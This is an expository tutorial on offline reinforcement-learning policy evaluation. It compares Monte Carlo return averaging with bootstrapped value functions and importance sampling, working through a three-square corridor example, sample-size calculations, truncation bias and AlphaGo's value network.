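# Monte Carlo Rollouts and Learned Value Functions for Evaluating Policies Offline

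## What is being estimated, and the two ways to estimate it

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of past decisions, usually made by a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing sequences of actions to collect reward. It is needed when testing the rule directly would be expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital, which has the treatment histories of past patients but would not let a partly trained rule treat new ones.

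There are two basic ways to estimate a policy's value. The Monte Carlo method adds up the rewards in each complete episode and averages the totals. The other method fits a function that predicts future reward, using training targets that include the function's own predictions. This is called bootstrapping, and it is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique known as the bootstrap. Monte Carlo has a reputation for being stable and easy to control, but also for being noisy and needing a lot of data. Whether it deserves either reputation depends a good deal on exactly what is being compared, so the definitions are especially important here.

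### A corridor with three squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses a vertical corridor of three squares as a first example, with S1 at the top, S2 in the middle and S3 at the bottom. There is an exit above S1 and another below S3. A walker can step up or down from any square, and the walk ends at either exit. Reaching the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

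The square where the walker stands is the state, the step is the action, and one whole walk is an episode. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return from a given step is the total reward from there to the end of the episode. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, often multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 1, a walk in the corridor has a return of 1 if it ends at the bottom and 0 if it ends at the top.

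Suppose the policy is to toss a fair coin in every square. The walker then reaches the bottom exit one quarter of the time from S1, half the time from S2, and three quarters of the time from S3. These three numbers make up the value function V, which gives the expected return from each state. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Stepping down from S2 gives no immediate reward and leads to S3, so Q(S2, down) = 0.75. Likewise, Q(S2, up) = 0.25. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, which is +0.25 for stepping down from S2 and −0.25 for stepping up. In any state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

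All of these quantities depend on the policy as well as the state. In the same corridor with the same rewards, a walker who steps down with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5 reaches the bottom exit from S2 with probability 16/17, about 0.94.

### The offline problem

Suppose an evaluator has a log of coin-tossing walks and wants the value of the 0.8 policy. The coin toss is the behaviour policy, which collected the data, and the 0.8 policy is the target policy. Nobody may send another walker down the corridor to add to the log.

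Levine and colleagues distinguish the offline setting from the older idea of "off-policy" learning, which covers any method that can use data from a different policy. Many off-policy methods still collect new data as they learn, and that data corrects mistakes. An offline evaluator must use only the log to estimate what would have happened under a different policy.

If the log came from the target policy, the sample mean of the observed returns would estimate the policy's value directly, as Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. With the coin-tossing log, the sample mean from S2 settles at 0.5 and stays there even after a million walks, although the right answer is 0.94. A better estimate is possible because the log records where each step leads and the reward at each exit. Importance sampling uses this information by reweighting the logged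 returns according to how much more likely the target policy was to take the logged actions. Fitted Q evaluation uses it by bootstrapping with the target policy's actions.

Both depend on coverage, which is how well the data cover the states and actions that the target policy would reach. If the earlier walkers had never stepped down from S3, no method could learn from their log that the bottom exit gives a reward. Fu and colleagues also observe that, in real logs, the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose the logged actions are often unavailable, for example when that policy mixes machine learning with hand-written business rules.

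### The two targets

To learn V from data, an algorithm nudges its current estimate for a state towards some target. The Monte Carlo target is the full return that followed,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_{T-1},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$ and the episode ends at step $T$. The bootstrapped target keeps only the first reward and substitutes a prediction for the rest:

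$$y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Methods that learn this way go by the name of temporal-difference (TD) learning.

One coin-tossing walk illustrates the difference between the two methods. It starts at S2, goes down to S3, back up to S2, up to S1 and out at the top. In this example, we assume the current estimates are exactly right.

| Step | Current V | Monte Carlo target | Bootstrapped target |
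|---|---|---|---|
| S2 to S3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| S3 to S2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| S2 to S1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| S1 to top exit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The walk ended without reward, so the Monte Carlo target is 0 at every step, even when the walker was one step from the reward. The bootstrapped target rises and falls with the walker's position.

The TD error is the bootstrapped target minus the current estimate. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, shows that the Monte Carlo error at any step equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that step to the end, as long as V does not change during the episode. In the walk above, the TD errors are +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. They add up to −0.5, which is the Monte Carlo error at the start (the return of 0 minus the estimate of 0.5).

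The Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode, while the bootstrapped target is available after each step (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). This matters less offline because the episodes are already over, but it is still a disadvantage for Monte Carlo when the log contains only fragments of episodes.

The table makes bootstrapping look better than it is, because it assumes correct predictions. If V starts at 0 everywhere and the logged walk goes from S2 to S3 and out at the bottom, Monte Carlo gives both squares a target of 1. Bootstrapping gives S3 a target of 1 but S2 a target of 0, since the prediction for S3 was still 0 when S2 was updated. Murphy works through this corridor with Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that estimates the value of the best policy. The reward shows up in the value of S3 after the first episode, S2 after the second and S1 after the third.

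### Three choices that people run together

Choosing between Monte Carlo rollouts and a learned value function involves at least three choices, which can be combined in almost any way: whether the training target is a full return or a bootstrapped one, whether the data come from the target policy, and whether the values are represented by a table or a neural network.

Bootstrapping doesn't require a neural network. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) describes a shop testing 100 versions of a web page, where visitors either click through to a common checkout page or leave. The Monte Carlo value of a version is the fraction of its visitors who bought something. The TD value is that version's click-through rate multiplied by the sale rate at checkout among all visitors who reached it, from any version. Both values can be calculated from the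 same log with simple arithmetic.

A network can also be trained without bootstrapping. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language network to predict, partway through a robot's attempt, the probability that the attempt would succeed. This is a value function with a single reward at the end and γ = 1. They trained it once with bootstrapped targets and once with the final outcome as the target at every moment, so every moment of a failed attempt had a target of 0. They also proved that, with perfect predictions, the two targets have the same expected value and the bootstrapped target varies no more than the final outcome.

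Averaged over four suites of the LIBERO manipulation benchmark, bootstrapping scored much higher on two measures of temporal consistency, which concern how the predictions change over the course of an attempt. It scored 0.84 and 0.77, while the Monte Carlo version scored 0.37 on both. The Monte Carlo version had a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.04 against 0.06. Wu and colleagues were comparing two learned value functions, not rollouts with a learned network.

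Keeping the choices separate matters most when assessing the claim that value functions are unstable. Murphy attributes the instability to the "deadly triad" of bootstrapping, data from another policy, and function approximation (a network or other formula in place of a table). Training can diverge when all three are present. A network fitted to logged returns does not bootstrap, so this criticism does not apply to it, though it may have other problems.

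An algorithm can also combine the two methods by adding up several observed rewards and then substituting a prediction for the rest. Varying the number of observed rewards gives a family of estimators between the two.

### What Monte Carlo means when the data are fixed

The simplest form is to average logged returns. *Monte Carlo Methods*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, gives the standard recipe, which is to estimate each state's value as the mean of the returns that followed the first visit to it in each episode. Each estimate is computed without using the estimates for other states, so an error in one doesn't spread to the others, but they also can't be used to improve the estimate for a rarely visited state.

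Where there are too many states for a table, the evaluator can fit a function to pairs of state and observed return by ordinary supervised learning. This is Monte Carlo regression. Cheikhi and Russo write it as a least-squares problem,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(s,\,G)} \big(V_\theta(s) - G\big)^2,$$

with θ standing for the adjustable parameters, and when the function is a table the solution is just the average again. Like the average, it estimates the value of whoever collected the data. *Transitive RL* (2025) accordingly describes the result as a "behavioral" value function. People forget this surprisingly easily once the values come out of a large network.

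In the remaining form, the evaluator produces new rollouts, in a simulator or from a saved state such as a stored game position. This is not strictly evaluation from the log, because the data is new. It still belongs in the comparison because nobody has to act in the real environment and the target policy can take its own actions, which removes the mismatch that spoiled the coin-tossing average. *Monte Carlo Methods* uses this approach to evaluate a blackjack policy that takes cards until it holds 20 or 21. There are 200 states, and after 500,000 simulated games the estimates are very good, though rougher for rare hands. To evaluate only one hand, the evaluator can start every game from it, and the computation needed does not depend on how many other states exist.

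Monte Carlo is also known for controllability because an evaluator who can run new rollouts can set the size of the error in advance by choosing how many to run and how long. Averaging a fixed log offers much less control because the amount of data is already set. Even with new rollouts, the evaluator controls only sampling error. Fu and colleagues include methods that learn a model of the environment from the log and run the target policy inside it. If that model is wrong, more rollouts make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error that comes from the model.

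### Error, and what the estimate is for

Another log of the same size would have given a somewhat different estimate, so the estimate $\hat v$ is a random quantity. Its bias is the gap between its average over all such logs and the true value $v$. Its variance is its average squared distance from its own average. Mean squared error combines them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v - v)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

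*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a low value of this quantity the definition of the goal.

In the corridor, the average of 100 coin-tossing walks from S2 has a variance of 0.0025. As an estimate of the coin-tossing policy's value, it has no bias, so its mean squared error is also 0.0025. As an estimate of the 0.8 policy's value, it has a bias of −0.44 and a mean squared error of about 0.197, nearly all of it from bias, which more walks would not reduce. An evaluator who guesses 0.9 without looking at any data has no variance and a bias of −0.04. That guess has a lower mean squared error than the average of 32 rollouts of the 0.8 policy, but only because it happens to be close to the true value. Bootstrapping deliberately makes the same kind of trade, accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance.

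In the usual terms, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the full return is unbiased but noisy because it sums random rewards over a whole episode. The bootstrapped target depends on only one random reward and one random transition, but it is biased as long as the predictions it uses are wrong. From S2 under the coin toss, the full return is 0 or 1, with variance 1/4. If the predictions are correct, the bootstrapped target is 0.25 or 0.75, with variance 1/16.

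How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. Sometimes the evaluator needs the value itself, for example to check a treatment policy against a safety threshold. Often the evaluator only has to rank candidate policies or pick the best one. Fu and colleagues score estimators separately on each task, using absolute error for the value, rank correlation for the ranking, and regret@k for the choice. Regret@k is how far the best of the k top-rated policies falls short of the best policy available. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) reports similar measures. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns healthcare, omits mean squared error on the grounds that estimates used for selection need only correlate well with the true values.

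A set of estimates can have a much lower average error than another and still lead to a worse choice of policy. Suppose three policies have true values of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.50. Estimates of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.20 are each wrong by 0.30, but they rank the policies correctly, so the regret is zero. Estimates of 0.86, 0.87 and 0.50 are wrong by only 0.05 on average, but the second policy has the highest estimate, and choosing it gives a regret of 0.14.

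The values that such benchmarks treat as true are Monte Carlo estimates made with unrestricted access to the environment. Fu and colleagues ran every candidate policy for at least 1,000 episodes and averaged the returns. The debate is over how to estimate a policy's value without that access.

"Stable" has two meanings in this literature, and Monte Carlo's reputation for stability draws on both. One is that training converges. A bootstrapping network's targets shift whenever its parameters change, which Murphy describes as "chasing its own tail", and under the deadly triad its values can grow without bound. Monte Carlo uses full returns as targets, and these stay fixed during training.

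The other meaning is that the estimate changes little when the evaluator repeats the fit with a new random seed or different settings. A fitted Q-function can converge every time and still give a different estimate for each learning rate. Offline, the evaluator has no trial run to check which estimate is right. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) did not extensively tune fitted Q evaluation because tuning an estimator from logged data alone is itself a research problem. Monte Carlo regression with a network also has seeds and learning rates, so it can have the same problem.

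A plain average of logged returns is exactly the same each time it is computed on the same 100 walks. Another 100 walks would typically change the average by about 0.05, but recomputing it on the old log doesn't reveal that variation.

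## Averaging complete returns: precision, control and cost

When the episodes come from the target policy, either because that policy collected the log or because the evaluator can run it in a simulator, the average return is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. A short calculation then relates the number of episodes to the likely size of the error, which is rarely possible with learned value functions.

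### Why the average is unbiased

A policy's value $v$ is by definition its expected return, so each complete episode supplies one random number whose mean is $v$. Averaging $N$ of them leaves the mean unchanged:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat v] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[G_i] = v.$$

This argument doesn't involve states, so it holds without the Markov property, which is the assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Bootstrapping relies on that assumption because it uses a prediction made from the next state in place of the rest of the episode.

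Suppose a robot's gripper motor overheats after several failed grasps, and the only record of the robot's state is a camera image. Hot and cool grippers look the same, so a value function fitted to images gives both the same blended value, and bootstrapping passes that value back to earlier moments. The average over complete attempts still converges to the true success rate. *Monte Carlo Methods* claims only that methods without bootstrapping "may be less harmed" when the Markov property fails.

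### How many episodes a given precision takes

If the $N$ episodes are independent and the return has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of the average is $\sigma^2/N$. The standard error is the square root of this, $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the smallest number of episodes that keeps the mean squared error at or below $\varepsilon^2$ is $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, rounded up.

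For a task with only success or failure, the return is 1 or 0 and its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. At $p = 0.80$ the variance is 0.16. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so an interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points takes

$$N = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.16}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}540 \text{ episodes}.$$

This uses a normal approximation and a guess at the success rate. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither. For independent returns that always lie between $a$ and $b$,

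$$\Pr\big(|\hat v - v| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2N\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

*Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) applies the same inequality to rollouts that all continue from one intermediate point in a model's reasoning. The guarantee costs about three times as many episodes at a success rate of 0.80:

| Half-width of 95% interval | Episodes, normal approximation at 0.80 | Episodes, Hoeffding |
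|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 185 |
| 5 points | 246 | 738 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 4,612 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | 18,445 |

Comparing two policies takes more, because both estimates contain error. Suppose the true success rates are 0.80 and 0.82, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each policy then needs

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.82 \times 0.18)}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}000 \text{ episodes}.$$

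A larger difference takes far fewer trials to detect. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy, with the same power and significance level. Starting both policies from the same initial conditions can also reduce the number of trials needed. If the paired outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, about 3,000 pairs would be enough to tell 0.80 from 0.82.

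Running 6,000 episodes may be feasible in a simulator, but it usually isn't on robot hardware. Evaluations of robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task and reports that this leaves an interval of about plus or minus 30 points when the success rate is near 0.5. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about single tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a Toyota Research Institute protocol with 50 rollouts per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. At a success rate of 0.80, the interval is about plus or minus 11 points with 50 rollouts and 5.5 with 200, so many of the small improvements that robotics papers report could easily be noise.

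These calculations assume independent episodes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, a robot does many jobs in one continuous run, and each job starts from whatever state the last one left. Each run therefore counts as one observation, unless the analysis accounts for the dependence between jobs. Suppose 1,540 jobs come in runs of 20, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2. By the usual formula for clustered samples, they provide as much information as about 320 independent jobs (1,540 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)). The interval is then plus or minus 4.4 points instead of 2.

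### What the evaluator controls

Monte Carlo's claim to controllability rests on this arithmetic. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) develops it into a procedure that also sets the length of each rollout. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the rewards after the first $l$ steps contribute at most $\gamma^l R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. To keep that omission below a tolerance $c$, the evaluator chooses

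$$l = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(c(1-\gamma)/R_{\max}\big)}{\ln\gamma} \right\rceil.$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, returns can approach 100, and stopping a rollout after 459 steps leaves at most 1 out of its return. The evaluator then keeps sampling rollouts until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Without discounting, no such cutoff is safe, so rollouts generally have to run until the episode ends.

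An evaluator who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after every episode and stops at the first significant result will find false differences more than 5% of the time, because every check is another chance of a false positive. Snyder and colleagues avoid this by comparing a new robot policy with an old one using a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of episodes, with results $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the old one (both between 0 and 1), the evaluator multiplies the score by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$, where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every pair and declare the new policy better once it reaches 20.

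On records of more than 4,500 hardware rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones, this method needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed sample size. Giving partial credit for progress also distinguished policies faster than scoring only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues control the rate of false positives rather than the width of an interval, but the evaluator again sets it in advance.

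Other authors prefer Monte Carlo for its stability. *ProAct* (2026), which trains language models to act in interactive environments, replaces the critic network with an average over rollouts because the network's noisy estimates often make training unstable. Monte Carlo is usually criticized for noise because single returns are noisy. Averaging many rollouts from the same state reduces that noise, and an evaluator with more compute can reduce it further by running more rollouts.

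"Control" can also mean steering what a policy does. Park (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*, trained a critic to score short action sequences proposed by a robot model with fixed parameters. Selecting actions by score raised the success rate on 18 tasks from 49.7% to 59.2%. A critic can do this well even if all its values are too high by the same amount, since only the ranking matters. Policies that take a desired return or advantage as input offer the same kind of control. Neither approach lets the evaluator control the error of a value estimate.

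With a fixed log of 200 on-policy episodes and a success rate of 0.80, the estimate has a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. Narrowing that margin requires collecting more episodes or using a learned prediction as well.

### Long episodes and rare rewards

The variance of a success rate can't exceed 0.25, however long the task, but the variance of a return that sums many rewards can grow with the task's length. Liu and colleagues show that, with $T$ steps left and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the expected squared return can be as large as $T^2R_{\max}^2$.

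How close the variance comes to that limit depends on how the rewards at different steps are correlated. If a robot earns a reward at each step and independent disturbances make each reward vary, the variance of the return is the sum of the rewards' variances and grows in proportion to $T$. If the robot instead earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and either stays up throughout with probability $p$ or falls immediately, the return is $T$ or 0 and its variance is $T^2p(1-p)$. Doubling the episode length then quadruples the number of episodes needed for the same absolute error, but doesn't change the number needed for the same error as a fraction of the largest possible return. Whether the longer horizon is a problem therefore depends on which kind of error matters.

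Rare, large rewards increase the number of episodes needed for a precise estimate. For example, two policies might both have a value of 1. One earns 1.25 in 80% of episodes and nothing otherwise, so its returns have a variance of 0.25. The other earns 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, so its returns have a variance of 99. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.1, the normal approximation gives about 96 episodes for the first policy and 38,000 for the second.

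The evaluator may also not notice the problem. In 100 episodes of the erratic policy, there is a 37% chance of never seeing the reward. The average and the standard error calculated from the sample are then both 0, so a badly wrong estimate looks perfectly precise. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it uses the range of possible returns instead of the observed spread, but it requires about 1.8 million episodes for the same interval.

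### What more rollouts cannot fix

Running more episodes cannot correct for a faulty simulator or for starting conditions that differ from those in real use. Time limits cause a less obvious problem.

Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, describe the problem in robot logs. Robots often drop an object and try again, and the operator eventually stops the attempt. The log then doesn't distinguish a robot that would never have succeeded from one that needed more time. Counting both as failures makes the policy look worse than it is, an error called truncation bias. For example, *V-VLAPS* (2026) trains a robot value function on outcomes that assign 0 to both failures and timeouts.

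Suppose that out of every 100 attempts, 70 succeed within the time limit, 15 fail and 15 are still going when time runs out. With more time, 10 of those last 15 would have succeeded, so the true success rate without a limit is 0.80. Counting timeouts as failures gives 0.70. After 1,540 attempts the confidence interval is 0.70 plus or minus 0.023, which excludes the true rate, and more attempts would only narrow the interval around 0.70.

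Leaving out the timeouts gives 70 out of 85, or 0.82, which is too high because hard attempts are more likely to run out of time. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports pass rates on tasks that a model finished under every setting, and warns that these rates do not estimate success on the excluded tasks. From the log alone, the robot's evaluator can say only that the success rate is between 0.70 and 0.85, give or take sampling error.

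The size of the effect varies widely. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that timeouts made up more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks for coding agents. Under the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness (the software that gives a model its tools) than with another, but a longer limit closed the gap. By contrast, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model usually used up its token limit when it failed, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, so most of the cut-off attempts would have failed anyway.

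Whether a timeout causes any bias also depends on what is being estimated. If the robot will face the same limit at work, running out of time is a failure and 0.70 is correct. If the limit exists only for the tester's convenience, the best remedy is to let episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for discounted tasks, extending episodes by the number of steps given by the cutoff formula above.

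When truncated episodes can't be extended, the missing part of the return has to be predicted. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends bootstrapping from the last state when an episode ends only because of the time limit. Wang and colleagues first compute values along the successful episodes, then use them to correct timed-out episodes that passed through similar states. In two simulated tasks and one cloth-folding task, this reduced truncation bias compared with both plain Monte Carlo and one-step TD learning. Their values measure closeness to completion, so they don't directly replace a success rate. Both methods also give up Monte Carlo's main advantage, because their targets contain predictions.

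### Fitting a function to returns

Averaging returns estimates the value of one starting point, or of one distribution of starting points. To estimate values for many states, including new ones, an evaluator can use Monte Carlo regression. The error then depends on how well the fitted function generalises, so $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ no longer describes it.

The effective amount of data is also smaller than the number of training pairs. An episode with 200 states supplies 200 pairs, but if the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, all 200 have the same target. A flexible network can learn to identify the episode and memorise its outcome.

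In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the development of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap. They first trained a network to predict the winner from every position in a collection of human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

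They then had one of their networks play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on the test set. Some of the improvement on new positions may come from the switch from human games to self-play, so the best evidence that this reduced overfitting is that the gap between training and test error nearly disappeared. Taking only one position per game required many more games. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that a game of Go has about 200 positions, so 150,000 games would have supplied the same number of training pairs.

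A similar problem appears in language models. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied a critic trained on mathematical answers, with the final result (right or wrong) as the target at every token. Fresh rollouts from intermediate points showed the chance of success jumping sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of their explanation is an identity. When every state in an episode has the same target, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

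$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{mean prediction} - \text{result})^2 + \text{variance of the predictions}.$$

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within an episode, including correct variation. In the coin-tossing walk from the previous section, the true values were 0.50, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and the return was 0, so the true values have an average squared error of 0.281. Predicting 0.50 at every step gives a lower error, 0.25, even though the true value depends on the walker's position.

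Over enough walks, predicting the true values gives the lowest squared error, because the best prediction for any state by that measure is its average return. The flattening therefore comes from limited data and imperfect training, not from a bias in the target. Li and colleagues reduced it by training the critic on only three widely spaced positions per answer, which lowered its error by 36%, 11% and 21% at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.

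### Rollouts against the value network in AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues also compared their value network with rollouts on positions from human expert games. They predicted the winner either with one pass through the network or with the average result of 100 rollouts. The network was consistently more accurate than rollouts that used a fast, weak policy. It came close to the accuracy of rollouts that used their strongest policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

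That ratio is about what one would expect, because 100 rollouts of roughly 150 moves each require 15,000 passes through a policy network, while the value network, which has a similar design, needs one. But the ratio leaves out the computation used for training. The 30 million training games would have supplied 100 rollouts for each of 300,000 positions. Training a value network saves computation overall if a program evaluates huge numbers of positions, but rollouts are the better choice for evaluating a few.

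The accuracy comparison tested predictions against the results of games between human experts, but rollouts with a weak policy estimate who would win if both sides continued to play weakly. A million of them would estimate that very precisely and still predict expert games badly. The fast rollouts therefore did poorly largely because their policy differed from the experts', and their low accuracy is little evidence about how well Monte Carlo evaluates the policy that produces the rollouts. In play, AlphaGo did best when it gave the network's prediction and the result of a fast rollout equal weight.

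### Collecting more informative episodes

An evaluator who can run some new episodes may be able to learn more from each one by running a policy other than the target policy, which is often not the most efficient one to run.

If the policy that earns 100 in 1% of episodes gets that reward from an action it chooses 1% of the time, the evaluator could take that action in every episode and multiply each return by 0.01, the ratio of the two probabilities. Every episode would then give exactly 1, the correct value, with no variance. For a single decision, the best rule is to choose each action with probability proportional to $\pi(a)\,|q(a)|$, where $\pi(a)$ is the target policy's probability of choosing action $a$ and $q(a)$ is the action's expected return.

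The rule requires the values the evaluator is trying to estimate. Liu and colleagues approximate these values from an existing log. For a sequence of decisions, they learn the expected squared return after each action and multiply the target policy's probabilities by its square root. They then run this behaviour policy and correct the returns by importance sampling. Mistakes in the learned function can increase the variance, but they don't bias the estimate. In a resource-matching problem, the method reduced variance by 42% to 49% compared with running the target policy. In a large grid world, it needed 540 steps to match the accuracy of 1,200 ordinary steps, and 420 when the log was larger. Neither comparison counts the work of collecting the log.

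In *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead continually shift probability towards actions that the data so far underrepresent, then take a plain average without reweighting. For example, suppose a policy chooses equally between an action that returns 2 and one that returns 4, so its value is 3, and the first three episodes return 2, 2 and 4. Another episode from the target policy would bring the average to 2.75 in expectation, while deliberately taking the second action would bring it to exactly 3.

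In a small grid world, the method cut the mean squared error from 0.000268 to 0.0000136, about a twentieth of its original value. In a pole-balancing task with continuous actions, it cut the error by only about a quarter. The method corrects chance imbalances in the policy's choices, so it can't reduce noise from the environment. It also requires choosing a step size, and the largest one tested made the method diverge on the discrete-action version of the pole-balancing task.

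Liu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots, along with BPG, an earlier method that searches for a low-variance behaviour policy during data collection. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to match 100 episodes of the target policy.

| Simulated robot | Liu and colleagues | BPG | Robust on-policy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 81 | 91 | 103 |
| Hopper | 54 | 89 | 100 |
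| Inverted double pendulum | 72 | 103 | 99 |
| Inverted pendulum | 35 | 95 | 90 |
| Walker | 70 | 92 | 91 |

Robust on-policy sampling saved at most 10% here, probably because these robots almost never return to exactly the same state, which leaves few repeated choices to balance. Each episode it collects also depends on the earlier ones, so the formula $\sigma^2/N$ doesn't apply to their average. The behaviour policy that Liu and colleagues learn stays fixed while new episodes are collected, so those episodes are independent, and the evaluator can still use the variance of the reweighted returns to plan in advance how many to run.

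## Reweighting returns collected by a different policy

Most logs come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Importance sampling lets an evaluator use complete observed returns from these logs, without learned predictions, by giving more weight to episodes that the target policy is more likely to produce than the logging policy. This reweighting adds variance, which can grow so quickly with episode length that even a huge log is nearly useless.

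### What an uncorrected log describes

Averaging the returns of the coin-tossing walks from S2 gives 0.5, but the 0.8 policy's value is 0.94. Monte Carlo regression doesn't fix this, even if the fitted function takes the action as an input. With enough walks, the function learns the coin toss's Q-values, and averaging these with the target policy's probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. This is still far too low because it corrects only the first step, and the returns also depend on the coin tosses that followed. Under the target policy, stepping down from S2 is worth 0.99. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, describe uncorrected multi-step data as "contaminated by the behavior policy".

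Regression on a log that pools several policies can produce values that don't belong to any policy. Suppose 100 walkers start at S2 and always step down, while another 100 start at S3 and always step up. All 200 pass through both squares, and half of them reach the bottom exit, so regression gives S2 and S3 a value of 0.5 each. S1 gets a value of 0, since only the walkers going up pass through it. A policy with these values would have to step up from S3 every time, or S3 would be worth more than S2, and step down from S2 every time, or S2 would be worth less than 0.5. A walker following that policy would go back and forth between the two squares forever and never collect the reward.

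### Ordinary importance sampling

The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The environment's part is the same for the target policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $b$, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. What remains is the weight of the episode:

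$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works. Writing $P_\pi(\tau)$ and $P_b(\tau)$ for the probabilities of an episode $\tau$ under the two policies,

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wG] = \sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = v.$$

The ordinary importance sampling estimate is the average of $w_iG_i$ over the $N$ logged episodes, and it is unbiased.

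In the corridor, a coin-tossing walk that goes straight down from S2 has a weight of (0.8/0.5)² = 2.56, and one that goes straight up has a weight of (0.2/0.5)² = 0.16. Each detour that returns to S2 multiplies the weight by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. A quarter of walks go straight down, a quarter go straight up, and half return to S2 after two steps and start again. The expected weighted return is therefore 0.64 / (1 − 0.32) = 0.94, which is the right answer.

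To use this method, the evaluator must know the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each logged action. If the log pools several policies, each episode needs the probabilities of the policy that produced it, which also solves the mixture problem. The method also requires coverage (often called overlap or support), meaning that the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take in the states it reaches. Without coverage, the estimate is too low on average when rewards are non-negative.

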